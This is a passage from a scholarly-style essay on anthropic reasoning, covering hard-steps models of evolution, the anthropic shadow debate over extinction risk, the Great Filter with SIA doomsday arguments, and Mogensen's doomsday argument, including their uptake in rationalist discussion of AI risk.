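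Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence gives the argument from evolution perhaps moderate support under SSA and strong support under SIA. This seems fair if the difficult part of building an intelligent machine corresponds to what happened after nervous systems appeared. If it corresponds to the nervous system itself, which evolved only once, the evidence supports the argument only weakly under SSA.

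### Estimating the waiting times

Carter assumed that some steps were hard and asked how many there were. In the 2021 study, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and Drexler of FHI, working with Bonsall, instead took the four transitions in the table as given and estimated how long each would be expected to take.

For a single step that took a time t, on a planet habitable for a time L, the likelihood of an expected waiting time β is:

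(1/β) e^(−t/β) / (1 − e^(−L/β))

The denominator is the probability that the step happens in time, and dividing by it corrects for the fact that we could only have observed a success. If t is 4.2 billion years and L is 5.2 billion, an expected time of 100 billion years makes our evidence about 13 times as probable as an expected time of one billion does. But as β rises further, the likelihood levels off at 1/L, so the evidence barely distinguishes 100 billion years from a trillion trillion. With several steps, the dates can likewise rule out very short waiting times but not very long ones.

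The prior therefore matters a great deal. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give equal probability to every tenfold range of waiting times from about five minutes (roughly how fast bacteria can divide) to 10^19 years. The next table gives the result for all four steps.

| Chance of completing all four steps while the Earth is habitable | Probability before using the dates | Probability after using the dates |
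|---|---|---|
| More than 1% | 18% | 0.03% |
| More than one in 10^12 | 39% | 1.4% |
| More than one in 10^24 | 71% | 11% |

They match the last two chances to rough numbers of stars in our galaxy and in the observable universe. If intelligence elsewhere requires similar transitions, then on these figures we are probably alone in both.

But the prior already gave 61% probability to chances below one in 10^12. The most extreme results also require a universe much larger than the part we can observe, since otherwise the universe would probably contain nobody.

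Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of upper limit is controversial, and calculate how far they would have to lower it to change the result. The limit on each step's expected time would have to fall to about four billion years to give an even chance that the Earth's probability of producing intelligence was above 10%. They consider limits that low unrealistic, because a transition might need a very rare combination of events. For example, a protein 300 units long has more than 10^285 possible shapes. Natural proteins fold within seconds because evolution has selected for ones that do, but no such selection existed before life began. This is a good reason to take long waiting times seriously, but not to prefer any particular upper limit.

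New fossils would probably not change these estimates much. Even if eukaryotes had appeared three billion years ago, their expected waiting time could still exceed a trillion years. Finding that life appeared within five million years of the Earth becoming habitable, or that it had a second, independent origin, would be enough to show that the origin of life is not extremely rare. Multicellular life is not among the study's uncertain steps because it has evolved more than 40 times.

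SIA reverses the conclusion because it weights each set of waiting times by its probability of producing observers, which rules out the extremely slow ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues leave open whether SIA is right, but note that it has other counterintuitive consequences, such as near-certainty that the universe is enormous. Whether the fossil record suggests that intelligent life is rare or common therefore depends on how one resolves the Sleeping Beauty problem.

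Small red stars last about a trillion years, and the chance of completing the steps grows as tⁿ, so most observers should have evolved on planets around them. Because we orbit a yellow star instead, the study also predicts that something makes planets around red stars at least 10,000 times less suitable for intelligent life, which astronomers can test.

### Whether there were any hard steps

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) questions whether any of the steps was hard. The team of earth scientists and astrophysicists considers five common candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotic cells, animals and humans. These are spaced fairly evenly in time, as Carter's model predicts, and each seems to have happened only once.

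They argue that a step can look unique without being improbable, because other lineages may have taken it and died out. Biologists long believed that only the ancestors of plants had turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis. Then biologists found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably never have found out.

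The first lineage to take a step may also stop others from taking it, as Shulman and Bostrom suggested for human intelligence. Once early life had filled the oceans, it could have consumed or outcompeted any new form of life. Later it added oxygen to the air, which destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun.

Mills and colleagues attribute our late appearance to oxygen. Humans need more than half of today's level, which the atmosphere has reliably had for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history. The Earth will become uninhabitable in about a billion years, so we arrived less than a third of the way through the period when humans could live here. On this view, we weren't late within that period, so hard steps aren't needed to explain when we arrived.

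Carter had already considered this idea in 2007 and replied that the rise of oxygen was itself a result of biological evolution, and probably followed from one of the hard steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested a version of it, in which the last two transitions could not begin until there was enough oxygen and, later, until vertebrates lived on land. This made short waiting times more probable, but they still found a probability of over 60% that the chance of intelligence was below one in 10^12. As before, much of that probability comes from the prior, because the dates can't exclude very long waiting times even when the steps look quick.

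Another difficulty is that oxygen took about four billion years to reach a breathable level, which is again close to the time the Sun allows for life on Earth. If oxygen usually takes far longer to reach that level, Carter's argument applies to oxygen instead of intelligence. Mills and colleagues accept that some version of the hard-steps model would then survive. They cite models in which oxygen was bound to rise once the right kind of photosynthesis had evolved, but they don't know whether the Earth was fast or slow compared with other planets. They claim only to have found a testable alternative to Carter's argument, not to have refuted it.

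One test is to examine the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If none of the steps was hard, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older planets like the Earth. If the origin of life was hard, even simpler signs of life should be rare. Finding oxygen would not show that the step from animals to human-level intelligence is easy, so Mills and colleagues propose testing that step by looking for signs of technology.

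## The dispute over the anthropic shadow, 2019 to 2026

Humans have survived about 200,000 years of eruptions, diseases and ice ages, which suggests that nature seldom destroys a species like ours. But a species that died out early would never have studied its own past, so our record could look reassuring even if the danger were great. The 2010 paper on the anthropic shadow described this kind of bias. In 2019 FHI researchers calculated how much it could distort an estimate of natural extinction risk, and in 2024 Thomas argued that it does not distort such estimates at all.

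### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, looked for a limit on the risk from all natural causes together. A list of known hazards might leave out unknown ones, but our ancestors were exposed to both. If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the probability that a species lasts at least t years is:

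e^(−μt)

The chance of surviving 200,000 years is roughly one in a million if the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 14,000, and almost 1 if the yearly risk is one in 100 million. Our survival therefore favours the lower rate by about a million to one, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. They say it is also likely to be below 1 in 87,000, the rate at which the same comparison gives ten to one. Both bounds are lower if the human record starts earlier.

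| Start of the record | Length in years | Bound at ten to one | Bound at a million to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Over a century, the two bounds in the first row come to about 0.1% and 0.7%. The odds compare how well different rates predict our survival, so they are not probabilities that the rate is below the bound. Someone who was nearly certain of a high rate could still believe in one after taking our survival into account, though that initial certainty seems hard to justify.

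The bounds cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen, so they don't apply to nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. They do help assess natural risks that modern life has made worse. If a natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out each year, then modern conditions such as air travel must have multiplied the original risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 under the strictest bound.

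### How far selection could distort the record

To test for bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that early humans had to take a further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own history. They then ask how probable a 200,000-year record is, given that the species lasts long enough to take this step.

In their simplest model, the step has the same chance of happening every year. Even if the step would take billions of years on average, the cautious bound changes only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and the other bound less than doubles. The changes are small because, if humans typically died out within 1,000 years, the few lineages that developed science in time would mostly have done so within about that period too, so their scientists would look back on a short history, unlike ours.

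The bias becomes serious only if developing science early is almost impossible. In the extreme case, developing science takes a fixed time τ, and the likelihood of a yearly risk μ becomes e^(−μ(t − τ)). If τ equals t, this is 1 for every μ, so our survival is no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. If the yearly risk of extinction were one in 10,000, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about one in 485 million (the paper says one in 200 million). If we take such luck seriously, we should also allow some chance that science could have developed early. People in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing does not look fixed.

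They also check the bounds against evidence that depends much less on our own survival. Mammal extinction rates are estimated at up to about 1.8 per species per million years, and a typical species of early human or close relative lasted between 600,000 and a million years. Both figures fit the bounds. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen every 17,000 years, which is more often than one of the bounds allows for human extinction, but most may not threaten humanity. Most other great apes show no sign of a population crash after the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago. If Toba had nearly wiped out our ancestors and they had survived by luck, we would expect it to have devastated other species too.

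### The supervolcano, the dog and the Martian

Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, thinks these estimates need no adjustment for selection. In his main example, one Earthling lives in each generation until life on Earth ends. Before each generation there is a chance P of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack is the nth Earthling. He knows Q but not P, and he finds that k eruptions have occurred. If n is large, Thomas says, Jack should be confident that P is close to the frequency he observes, k/n.

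The probability of this history has the same form as in the second model of the 2010 paper. Life's chance of surviving k eruptions, Q^k, is a factor that does not contain P, so it cancels when Jack compares values of P. He can therefore treat the eruptions like heads from a coin of unknown bias.

A defender of the anthropic shadow can accept this algebra and still deny that Jack may use it, because he could never have observed a fatal eruption. Thomas answers with a series of cases that starts with a coin and changes one detail at a time. In the first, Jacob tosses a coin repeatedly while his dog, Gemma, watches. Each time it lands heads, she has a known chance of barking, but she never does. Once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from her silence.

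The next case replaces Jacob with Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth, and the barks with fatal eruptions. Mars is safe, so Jill would exist whatever happened on Earth. The only new feature is that the eruptions affect how many people will ever live, and Thomas thinks this should make no difference to her estimate.

Jack and Jill live at the same time and can share nearly all their evidence. Both know the history of eruptions, that Jack and Jill exist, and "I am either Jack or Jill". Jack's only further evidence is that he is Jack. Given the shared evidence, he could be either person whatever P is, so being Jack is no more probable if P is high than if it is low. If Jill may trust the observed frequency, so may Jack. Jill could have found a fatal eruption in her past and Jack could not, but in Thomas's view our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, regardless of whether we could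 have had different evidence.

Thomas argues that the fishing net supports the opposite conclusion only if its mesh has nothing to do with the pond. In that case, a catch of big fish is no evidence about small ones, because the mesh is too coarse to hold them. But if somebody had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the coarse mesh would itself be evidence that the pond has no small fish. Jack's existence is like the net designed for the pond, because an nth Earthling is more likely to exist if eruptions are rare.

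### Why 5.5 is not a correction factor

Thomas argues that long survival is evidence that potentially fatal eruptions are rare, but that, given that life has survived, the record is evidence for a true rate higher than the observed one. He claims that these two effects cancel, so the observed rate is a reliable guide.

Suppose life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, and Jack finds one eruption in eleven generations. The table compares two possible values of P.

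| Probability of the evidence | If P is 1/2 | If P is 1/11 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives eleven generations | 0.14% | 39% | 280 to 1 for 1/11 |
| There was one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 9.9% | 4 to 1 for 1/2 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |
| A coin with this chance of heads lands heads once in eleven tosses | 0.54% | 39% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

Survival is strong evidence for the lower value of P, because life seldom survives eleven generations of frequent eruptions. When life does survive, one eruption is typical if P is 1/2 but unusually many if P is 1/11, so the record shifts the odds slightly back towards 1/2. The result is the same as for the coin.

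Ćirković and colleagues obtained their factor of 5.5 from the same figures, by dividing a true chance of 1/2 by the frequency of 1/11 in survivors' records. Someone who already knows P can correctly use the factor to work out how few eruptions survivors should expect to find. But Jack has to reason in the other direction, from the eruptions to P. If he multiplies his observed frequency by 5.5, he accounts for survivors seeing few eruptions but ignores that survival makes a low P more probable.

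Thomas compares this to base-rate neglect, such as relying on a negative medical test while ignoring how common the disease is among people like the patient. He applies the same reasoning to disasters that nobody could survive. The 2010 paper held that we should have no confidence in historical estimates of their probability. Thomas compares a long history without such a disaster to a coin landing tails a thousand times in a row, from which we should conclude that the chance of heads is close to zero.

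### The earlier estimates recalculated

The adjusted likelihood in the 2019 study takes it as given that humans became observers at some point. Thomas objects that this is itself evidence of a low extinction rate, because humans had to survive in order to become observers. We also know that it happened within the 200,000 years that have passed. If S is the time observers take to appear, the probability of all this evidence is:

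P(S ≤ t, given that the species lasts t years) × e^(−μt)

The first factor does not depend on μ, so in Thomas's version the original bounds stand however long science takes to develop. They hold even if it always takes 200,000 years, the case that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had to dismiss as implausible. The practical difference is small, since they had already concluded that bias was unlikely to change their bounds much.

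The difference is larger for Tegmark and Bostrom's 2005 estimate of vacuum decay. They relied on the Earth's late formation because they thought our survival could not count as evidence, but Thomas counts it. The probability that our region has escaped vacuum decay for the universe's history is e^(−13.7/τ), where τ is the average time between such events in billions of years. (Thomas calls the 13.7 billion years the Earth's age, which must be a slip.) This probability falls to 5% when τ is about 4.5, so his lower bound on τ at 95% confidence is 4.5 billion years, compared with Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion. At 99.9% confidence, the same formula gives about 2 billion, compared with their 1.1 billion.

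### The premise about chance

Thomas's argument depends on the premise that if Jill knows the chance of an eruption, her credence in an eruption should equal that chance, even when the eruption will affect how many people ever exist. A defender of the shadow can dispute this premise.

Suppose a fair coin decides whether a world contains 10 people or 100, and you don't yet know which person you are. Under SSA, learning that you are Jill favours the smaller world by ten to one. Your credence can therefore match the coin's chance before you learn who you are or afterwards, but not both. Thomas says it should match afterwards, because ordinary reasoning about coins should not depend on how many people a toss will create. He accepts whatever follows for the bizarre case of someone who has no idea who she is. A supporter of SIA can have both, because SIA's weighting cancels the shift towards the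 smaller world.

A defender of the anthropic shadow who says that credence should match the chance beforehand can point to SSA with a wide reference class, which makes Quantum Joe disregard a known chance in the same way. But this doesn't restore the shadow, which was supposed to arise because Jack's existence, unlike Jill's, depends on past eruptions. This form of SSA favours hypotheses on which fewer people ever live, as the doomsday argument does, and it affects Jill as well as Jack.

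The Global Priorities Institute issued Thomas's paper as a working paper in September 2024. No journal version or published reply seems to have appeared by October 2026.

### A blue sky, two guns and many planets

Critics on internet forums had reached much the same conclusion earlier. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Crisford (2022) imagines a planet where catastrophes kill nobody but may turn the sky permanently green. People who see a blue sky have, on average, experienced fewer catastrophes than the true rate would predict. Correcting for this would raise their estimate of the rate, but the blue sky is also evidence that catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, likewise argues that this kind of inference applies to anything subject to selection, not only to observers. Defenders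 of the anthropic shadow therefore have to explain why existing should be treated differently from seeing a blue sky.

One explanation is that nobody should ever be surprised to exist, so survival is never evidence. Crisford tests this with Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and live. If survival were not evidence, you would have no reason to keep the same gun for a second round. But people who keep their gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while people who switch have about one chance in 1,000, because they are certain to use the dangerous gun once. In the comments, Jonas Moss at first argued that you learn nothing from surviving, since you could not have observed your own death. He withdrew his arguments after this example, but remained uncomfortable with pretending that we could have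 observed our own non-existence.

Other forum critics ask what policy you would choose before the danger begins. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two tails, and you die if it lands heads. After you survive ten tosses, Bayes's rule puts the chance that the next one kills you at 1 in 2,050. If survival were not evidence, the chance would still be 1 in 4. Before the first toss, you would not tell your later self to bet as if it were still 1 in 4, because your heirs could expect to lose money.

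The anthropic shadow is easier to defend if the universe contains a great many inhabited planets. Some people will then reach our stage of history however dangerous planets are, so it is no surprise that somebody has. If the reference class under SSA contains only people at that stage, the odds of 280 to 1 for survival in the table above disappear, and the 4 to 1 in favour of frequent eruptions, which is the anthropic shadow, remains.

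Crisford accepts that the argument works under these assumptions but considers the reference class arbitrary. People at "our stage" could be those who live 4.5 billion years after their planet formed or, say, 100,000 years after their species began to use language. If the class also includes people at earlier and later stages, survival counts as evidence again, and the result is the ordinary estimate combined with the doomsday argument. Under SIA, there is no shadow whichever class you choose.

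Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a method that accounts for both the probability that someone with your memories would exist and the probability that you would be that person. They argue that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. A class limited to our stage of history seems too small for a question about how many planets reach that stage.

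Even with many planets and the narrow class, the shadow arises only if all the planets share the same unknown rate of catastrophe. If some planets are safe and others dangerous, most survivors live on the safe ones, so a survivor should think her own planet is probably safe. The argument therefore suits vacuum decay, which depends on the laws of physics, better than it suits the 2010 paper's best example, supervolcanoes, which depend at least partly on a planet's geology.

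The idea still has supporters. *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025) assumes the idea is valid and extends it to the future. akarlin argues that if worlds that survive advanced AI contain or simulate most observers, we should take seriously the possibility that a smaller disaster, such as a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, will delay dangerous AI. This is very different from the original argument, which was that we shouldn't take comfort from past survival. One commenter objected that akarlin's argument amounts to believing in magic under another name. Another, avturchin, defended selection effects as the best explanation of why life on Earth has lasted four billion years without a runaway freeze or greenhouse, even though the Sun's brightness has changed. Selection may explain why survivors find such a history, but it doesn't follow that the Earth's climate is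 more fragile than its record suggests.

### Nuclear near misses

People also use the shadow to argue that surviving the Cold War is no evidence of how dangerous it was, because we would not be here if it had ended in extinction. Taylor (2023) tests this claim with a simple model in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*. A cold war has a 99% chance of causing extinction if the risk is high and a 10% chance if it is low, and high and low risk are equally probable beforehand. A billion people live before the war, and another billion live after it if humanity survives.

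In a universe with only one inhabited world, SSA and SIA both give odds of 90 to 1 that the risk was low, because humanity had a 90% chance of surviving a low risk and a 1% chance of surviving a high one. Taylor had expected SSA to support the shadow in this case. The two rules disagree only if the possibilities that fit your evidence contain different numbers of people, and here both contain two billion. If low risk also meant a much larger future population, SSA would bring back the doomsday argument, but survival would still be evidence of low risk.

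If there are many worlds, all with a cold war and the same level of risk, the same numbers show how much the result depends on the reference class.

| Worlds in the universe | Rule | Odds that the risk was low |
|---|---|---|
| One | SSA or SIA | 90 to 1 |
| Many | SIA | 90 to 1 |
| Many | SSA, with everyone before and after the war in the class | 48 to 1 |
| Many | SSA, with only people after the war in the class | 1 to 1 |

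Only the last combination makes survival worthless as evidence.

Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors, which further weakens the case for a shadow. Taylor reports Michael Vassar's point that if nuclear wars were common and people usually rebuilt afterwards, most observers would live after such a war and could find traces of it. We have found none. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy thought the chance of nuclear war was between a third and a half. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues combine his estimate with the assumption that one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction. The risk of extinction that year would then have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their cautious bound for all natural causes. But if people survive 999 of every 1,000 nuclear wars, even the 2010 formula changes an estimate of the risk of nuclear war by less than 0.1%.

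The analysis of Jack's eruptions also applies to near misses. A crisis that passes without war is evidence that crises happen and that they do not always lead to war. Someone who knows how many crises there have been can therefore estimate how often they occur and how dangerous each one is, with no extra correction for having survived them.

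## How anthropic arguments entered rationalist and effective-altruist reasoning about AI

The doomsday argument, the simulation argument and the anthropic shadow all appear in writing about the dangers of advanced AI, mostly among rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities. Rationalists use forums such as LessWrong to discuss how to reason better. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Both communities had close ties to FHI, but that doesn't prove that any particular argument came from there.

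### From the Extropians to LessWrong

Ties among the people involved predate the institute. In the 1990s Bostrom joined the Extropians, an online transhumanist community with its own mailing list. Sandberg was also a member, and according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, he became one of Bostrom's earliest hires. By 1997 Bostrom was discussing the doomsday argument on a mailing list. The economist Robin Hanson criticised that argument in 1998 and later became an FHI research associate.

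In November 2006 Hanson, Bostrom, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and several others launched Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in how people form beliefs. A notice dated 23 November, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), describes the blog as part of FHI. FHI apparently did not pay the writers, since according to the blog's *About* page, none of the organisations listed as supporters paid anyone to blog.

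Yudkowsky wrote daily on Overcoming Bias from August 2007 to May 2009, when the blog got about 250,000 page views a month. LessWrong branched off from it in early 2009, and he moved his old posts there to give the new site content. Sandberg counts Overcoming Bias as part of FHI's early outreach and calls it a seed for LessWrong.

We can trace a particular argument from Oxford to another writer only if that writer names the source or uses its vocabulary. Hanson wrote in 2010 that an anthropic argument had changed his estimate of extinction risk. Later writers on AI use the terms "anthropic shadow" and "strong self-sampling assumption", which come from Bostrom and his co-authors. Ideas also travelled to Oxford. In *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”*, Armstrong says that he based his FHI report on his LessWrong posts.

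Other arguments only resemble FHI's work. For example, the forum post *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* uses the Copernican principle to argue that humanity is probably not unique. Gott had used the same principle in 1993, and astronomers knew it long before that, so the writer could have learned it from a source other than FHI.

Effective altruists took more from FHI's work on existential risk than from its work on anthropics. According to Sandberg, they adopted the institute's concern with existential risk and its habit of thinking about humanity's place in the universe, while FHI began to choose topics by where its work would make the most difference. Ord, who helped found the movement, published *The Precipice* in 2020, which Sandberg calls the first book about existential risk for a wide audience. The main anthropic contribution to this literature is probably a 2019 paper,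 co-written by Ord, that puts an upper bound on the risk of natural extinction. Sandberg thinks the paper makes a strong case that human-made risks are larger than natural ones, but it does not estimate the risk from AI.

### The Great Filter

In a 1998 essay, Hanson introduced the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes it rare for dead matter to become a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. In *Beware future filters* (2010), he notes that we can see more than 10^20 stars that are billions of years old, and that none has given rise to such a civilisation. The chance that any one star does so must therefore be very small, perhaps below one in 10^20. Our future depends on how much of this improbability comes after our present stage rather than before it.

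The probabilities of successive steps multiply, so Hanson divides up the filter on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a tenth of a filter of 10^20 is a factor of 10^2. If even that much lies ahead of us, our chance of spreading through space is at most 1%. In a 2008 essay in *MIT Technology Review*, Bostrom explained why he hoped the search for extraterrestrial life would find nothing. If life had begun independently on Mars, for instance, the origin of life could hardly be the improbable step, so more of the filter would probably lie in our future.

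This reasoning treats the lack of any sign of alien civilisations as ordinary evidence and doesn't require a choice between SSA and SIA. Katja Grace, then a student at the Australian National University, added SIA to it. In *SIA doomsday*, a blog post dated 23 March, Grace (2010) compares possible worlds in which the filter comes at different stages. In worlds where it comes late, many civilisations reach our stage and then fail. SIA gives those worlds more weight because they contain more people in our position.

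Suppose there are a billion planets where life might begin, and consider two hypotheses that seem equally probable. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

| | Filter mostly behind us | Filter mostly ahead of us |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a planet reaches our stage | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 |
| Civilisations that reach our stage | 10 | 10 million |
| Chance that such a civilisation spreads | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million |
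| Average number that spread | 1 | 1 |
| Credence before SIA | 50% | 50% |
| Credence after SIA | 0.0001% | 99.9999% |

Both hypotheses imply that about one civilisation spreads, so an empty sky is about equally likely under either. But a million times as many civilisations reach our stage if the filter is late, so SIA multiplies the odds of a late filter by a million. This lowers our estimated chance of spreading through space from about 5% to about one in five million.

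Let p be the chance that a planet reaches our stage and f the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to spread. We see no sign of other civilisations, which limits the product p × f. If we hold that product fixed, SIA weights each hypothesis in proportion to p, and therefore to 1/f. SIA thus gives more weight to hypotheses on which we are less likely to spread.

In her honours thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), Grace applied two other rules to the same model. Neal's full non-indexical conditioning raises the estimated risk much as SIA does, because a person with your exact memories is more likely to exist if many civilisations reach our stage. SSA usually raises it too, for the same reason that it supports the doomsday argument, but it gives a different result with some parameters. Grace concluded that if we are confident that one of these rules is correct,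 we should think extinction more likely than we did before.

Hanson had adopted SIA in 1998 partly because it blocks the doomsday argument, so he was dismayed to find that SIA led to a new doomsday argument. He wrote that he had "drastically" increased his estimate of existential risk and was much keener to build refuges. This is the clearest documented case of an anthropic argument changing what someone in these communities feared. He still thought it most likely that nearly all the filter lies behind us, perhaps at the origin of life.

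### Objections to Grace's argument

Some objections are about timing. In *SIA won't doom you*, a LessWrong contributor withdrew his earlier support for the argument because inferences from the filter depend on the date, and we know roughly how old the galaxy is. An empty sky is bad news only if other civilisations reached our stage long enough ago to have spread by now. If they all reached it about when we did, the sky would look empty even if spreading were easy. The argument can still hold if many civilisations now would also mean many in the distant past, which seems likely because most stars suited to complex life are probably older than the Sun. Another forum critic, in *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, later decided that his own objection had failed.

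The argument is harder to apply to an infinite universe, which SIA favours over any finite one. If a fixed share of planets in an infinite universe reaches our stage, there are infinitely many civilisations like ours whether that share is one in a hundred or one in a trillion, so counting them no longer favours a late filter. A supporter could instead compare how densely the civilisations fill space, but this requires a rule that SIA does not contain.

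The best objection comes from the simulation argument. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* begins its case against Grace with uncertainty about how rare life is. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had shown in 2018 that scientists' uncertainty about how often life begins spans about 200 orders of magnitude. An empty sky is therefore not very surprising and gives little reason to fear a late filter, unless one uses SIA to rule out the hypotheses on which life hardly ever begins. The objection relies on the fact that SIA also counts simulated people.

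In the table, about one civilisation spreads under either hypothesis. Suppose it runs a trillion simulated histories of civilisations at our stage. There are a trillion and ten histories like ours if the filter is behind us, and a trillion and ten million if it is ahead. The odds in favour of the late filter therefore fall from a million to one to almost exactly even. Someone who accepts SIA should also favour worlds where more civilisations survive, because those worlds contain more simulations.

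This removes Grace's reason to expect a late filter, but a follower of SIA who reasons this way must think she is almost certainly simulated, and the simulators may never let her civilisation spread. The objection also requires that conscious simulations are possible and that successful civilisations want to run them. Someone who doubts either may still have to accept Grace's conclusion.

### Why an AI would make a poor filter

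Hanson credits Grace with an argument against treating a late filter as support for fears about AI. A technology that nearly every civilisation invents and then dies of would explain the silence, but a powerful AI that destroyed its makers to pursue its own goals would probably need matter and energy, and would spread through space to get them. The stock example is an AI that turns everything into paperclips. If such AIs were common, Hanson writes, "we'd see the paperclips out there".

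An expanding AI therefore counts as a civilisation that gets through the filter. For the same reason, he excludes both descendants with alien values and fast-spreading grey goo, self-copying machines that consume whatever they meet. The dangers left on his list are slow grey goo, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear war, a totalitarian state that ends growth, and hostile aliens.

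Taken literally, Grace's argument implies that people should be less afraid of an AI that conquers the galaxy. In the worked example, SIA lowers the chance of anything spreading from Earth, including an AI, to about one in five million. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* reaches a similar conclusion by presuming that we are typical. It argues that we have good reason to worry about the Great Filter but none to worry about an AI that expands without limit. Both conclusions depend on how many other civilisations there have been. If we are alone because life is rare, we can't infer anything about our own AI from the lack of visible AIs elsewhere.

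Some kinds of AI could still be a filter. An AI might kill its makers and then stop working, or have goals it could achieve without leaving its planet. A civilisation might also destroy itself just before it built such a machine, perhaps with weapons that depend on weaker AI. However, it is unlikely that nearly every species would invent its technologies in an order that led to this.

An AI that spreads very fast is another exception, because an observation selection effect could hide it. Suppose it sets out from a billion light-years away. At half the speed of light, it would arrive a billion years after its light did, leaving plenty of time for someone here to see it coming. At 99% of the speed of light, it would arrive only about ten million years after its light. Few observers would ever live in that gap, and there would be none afterwards. Seeing no sign of such an AI is therefore strong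 evidence against slow expansion but only weak evidence against very fast expansion.

Tegmark and Bostrom faced the same problem with vacuum decay, and their answer also applies here. If fast expansion were common, most observers would live early in the universe's history, before the expansion reached them, so our late arrival is some evidence that it is uncommon. In the forum discussion *AI x-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi paradox*, one participant made an exception only for an act that ended the whole universe at once, which would need no machines to spread.

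### Mogensen's second doomsday argument

Many people who work on AI risk believe the next few decades could permanently determine humanity's future. If so, those now alive are among the most important people who will ever live. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, based a doomsday argument on how surprising this would be.

*Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen 2019) starts from a view that Mogensen finds in Carl Sagan, John Leslie and Derek Parfit. On this view, our species has recently become able to destroy itself and may soon be able to secure its future by settling other planets, and people living in this "time of perils" can do more to help or harm the long-term future than anyone who lives after it. Mogensen measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference, good or bad, that any act available to her would make to the total value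 of history, so she can be important without making that difference or even trying to.

He considers two hypotheses about how many people will ever live. On H1, we do not survive the time of perils, and the total is 100 billion. On H2, it is 100 trillion. On both hypotheses, 10 billion people live during the time of perils, and only they are as important as we are. They make up 10% of everyone on H1 but only 0.01% on H2. By SSA, being one of them favours H1 by a thousand to one. If your credence in H1 was 5%, it rises to about 98%, as in the original doomsday argument.

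Mogensen rejects the original argument but thinks that his own survives. His reasoning has three steps.

- SIA multiplies the odds of H2 by a thousand. You can cancel this just by noting "I am here now", if exactly one person occupies your place and time on either hypothesis.
- Your birth rank then adds nothing. Anyone whose place is occupied on both hypotheses must have been born before all the people who exist only on H2, and this is the only part of the information in your birth rank that favours H1.
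- "I am here now" does not tell you how important you are. Your importance is therefore new evidence for H1, and to cancel it with SIA you would have to use SIA twice.

The third step does not seem to follow, even with his own numbers. If your place is occupied on both hypotheses, you are one of the first 100 billion people, and the same ten billion of those are important on both H1 and H2. The chance that you are important is therefore 10% either way, so learning that you are leaves your credence at 5%. Mogensen is right that your location doesn't entail your importance, but evidence that is equally probable on both hypotheses favours neither, even if what you already know doesn't entail it.

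A direct count under SIA gives the same answer. Ten billion people have your evidence whether humanity dies out or not, so the probability of extinction does not shift, and the order in which you learned things makes no difference. The new argument, like the old one, seems to need SSA with a wide reference class and no SIA.

Mogensen considers which of our beliefs about history we could change to avoid the problem. If the risk of extinction stayed at 15% a century, we would not be unusual in facing it, but extinction would be more likely than not within 450 years. The risk might instead fall and then rise again when the stars burn out, in about 10^14 years. People alive then would also face great danger, but they would have far less future to save, so we would still be unusually important.

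The other possibility is that we can do almost nothing about the risks we face. Mogensen compares us to a herd of triceratops watching the asteroid approach. If we are that powerless, we are not especially important, and there is no surprise to explain. He leans towards this conclusion but is unsure what it implies for people who try to reduce extinction risk. They would certainly find it unwelcome, because it leaves open a good future for humanity only by denying that they can make one more likely.

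### Whether this is the most important century

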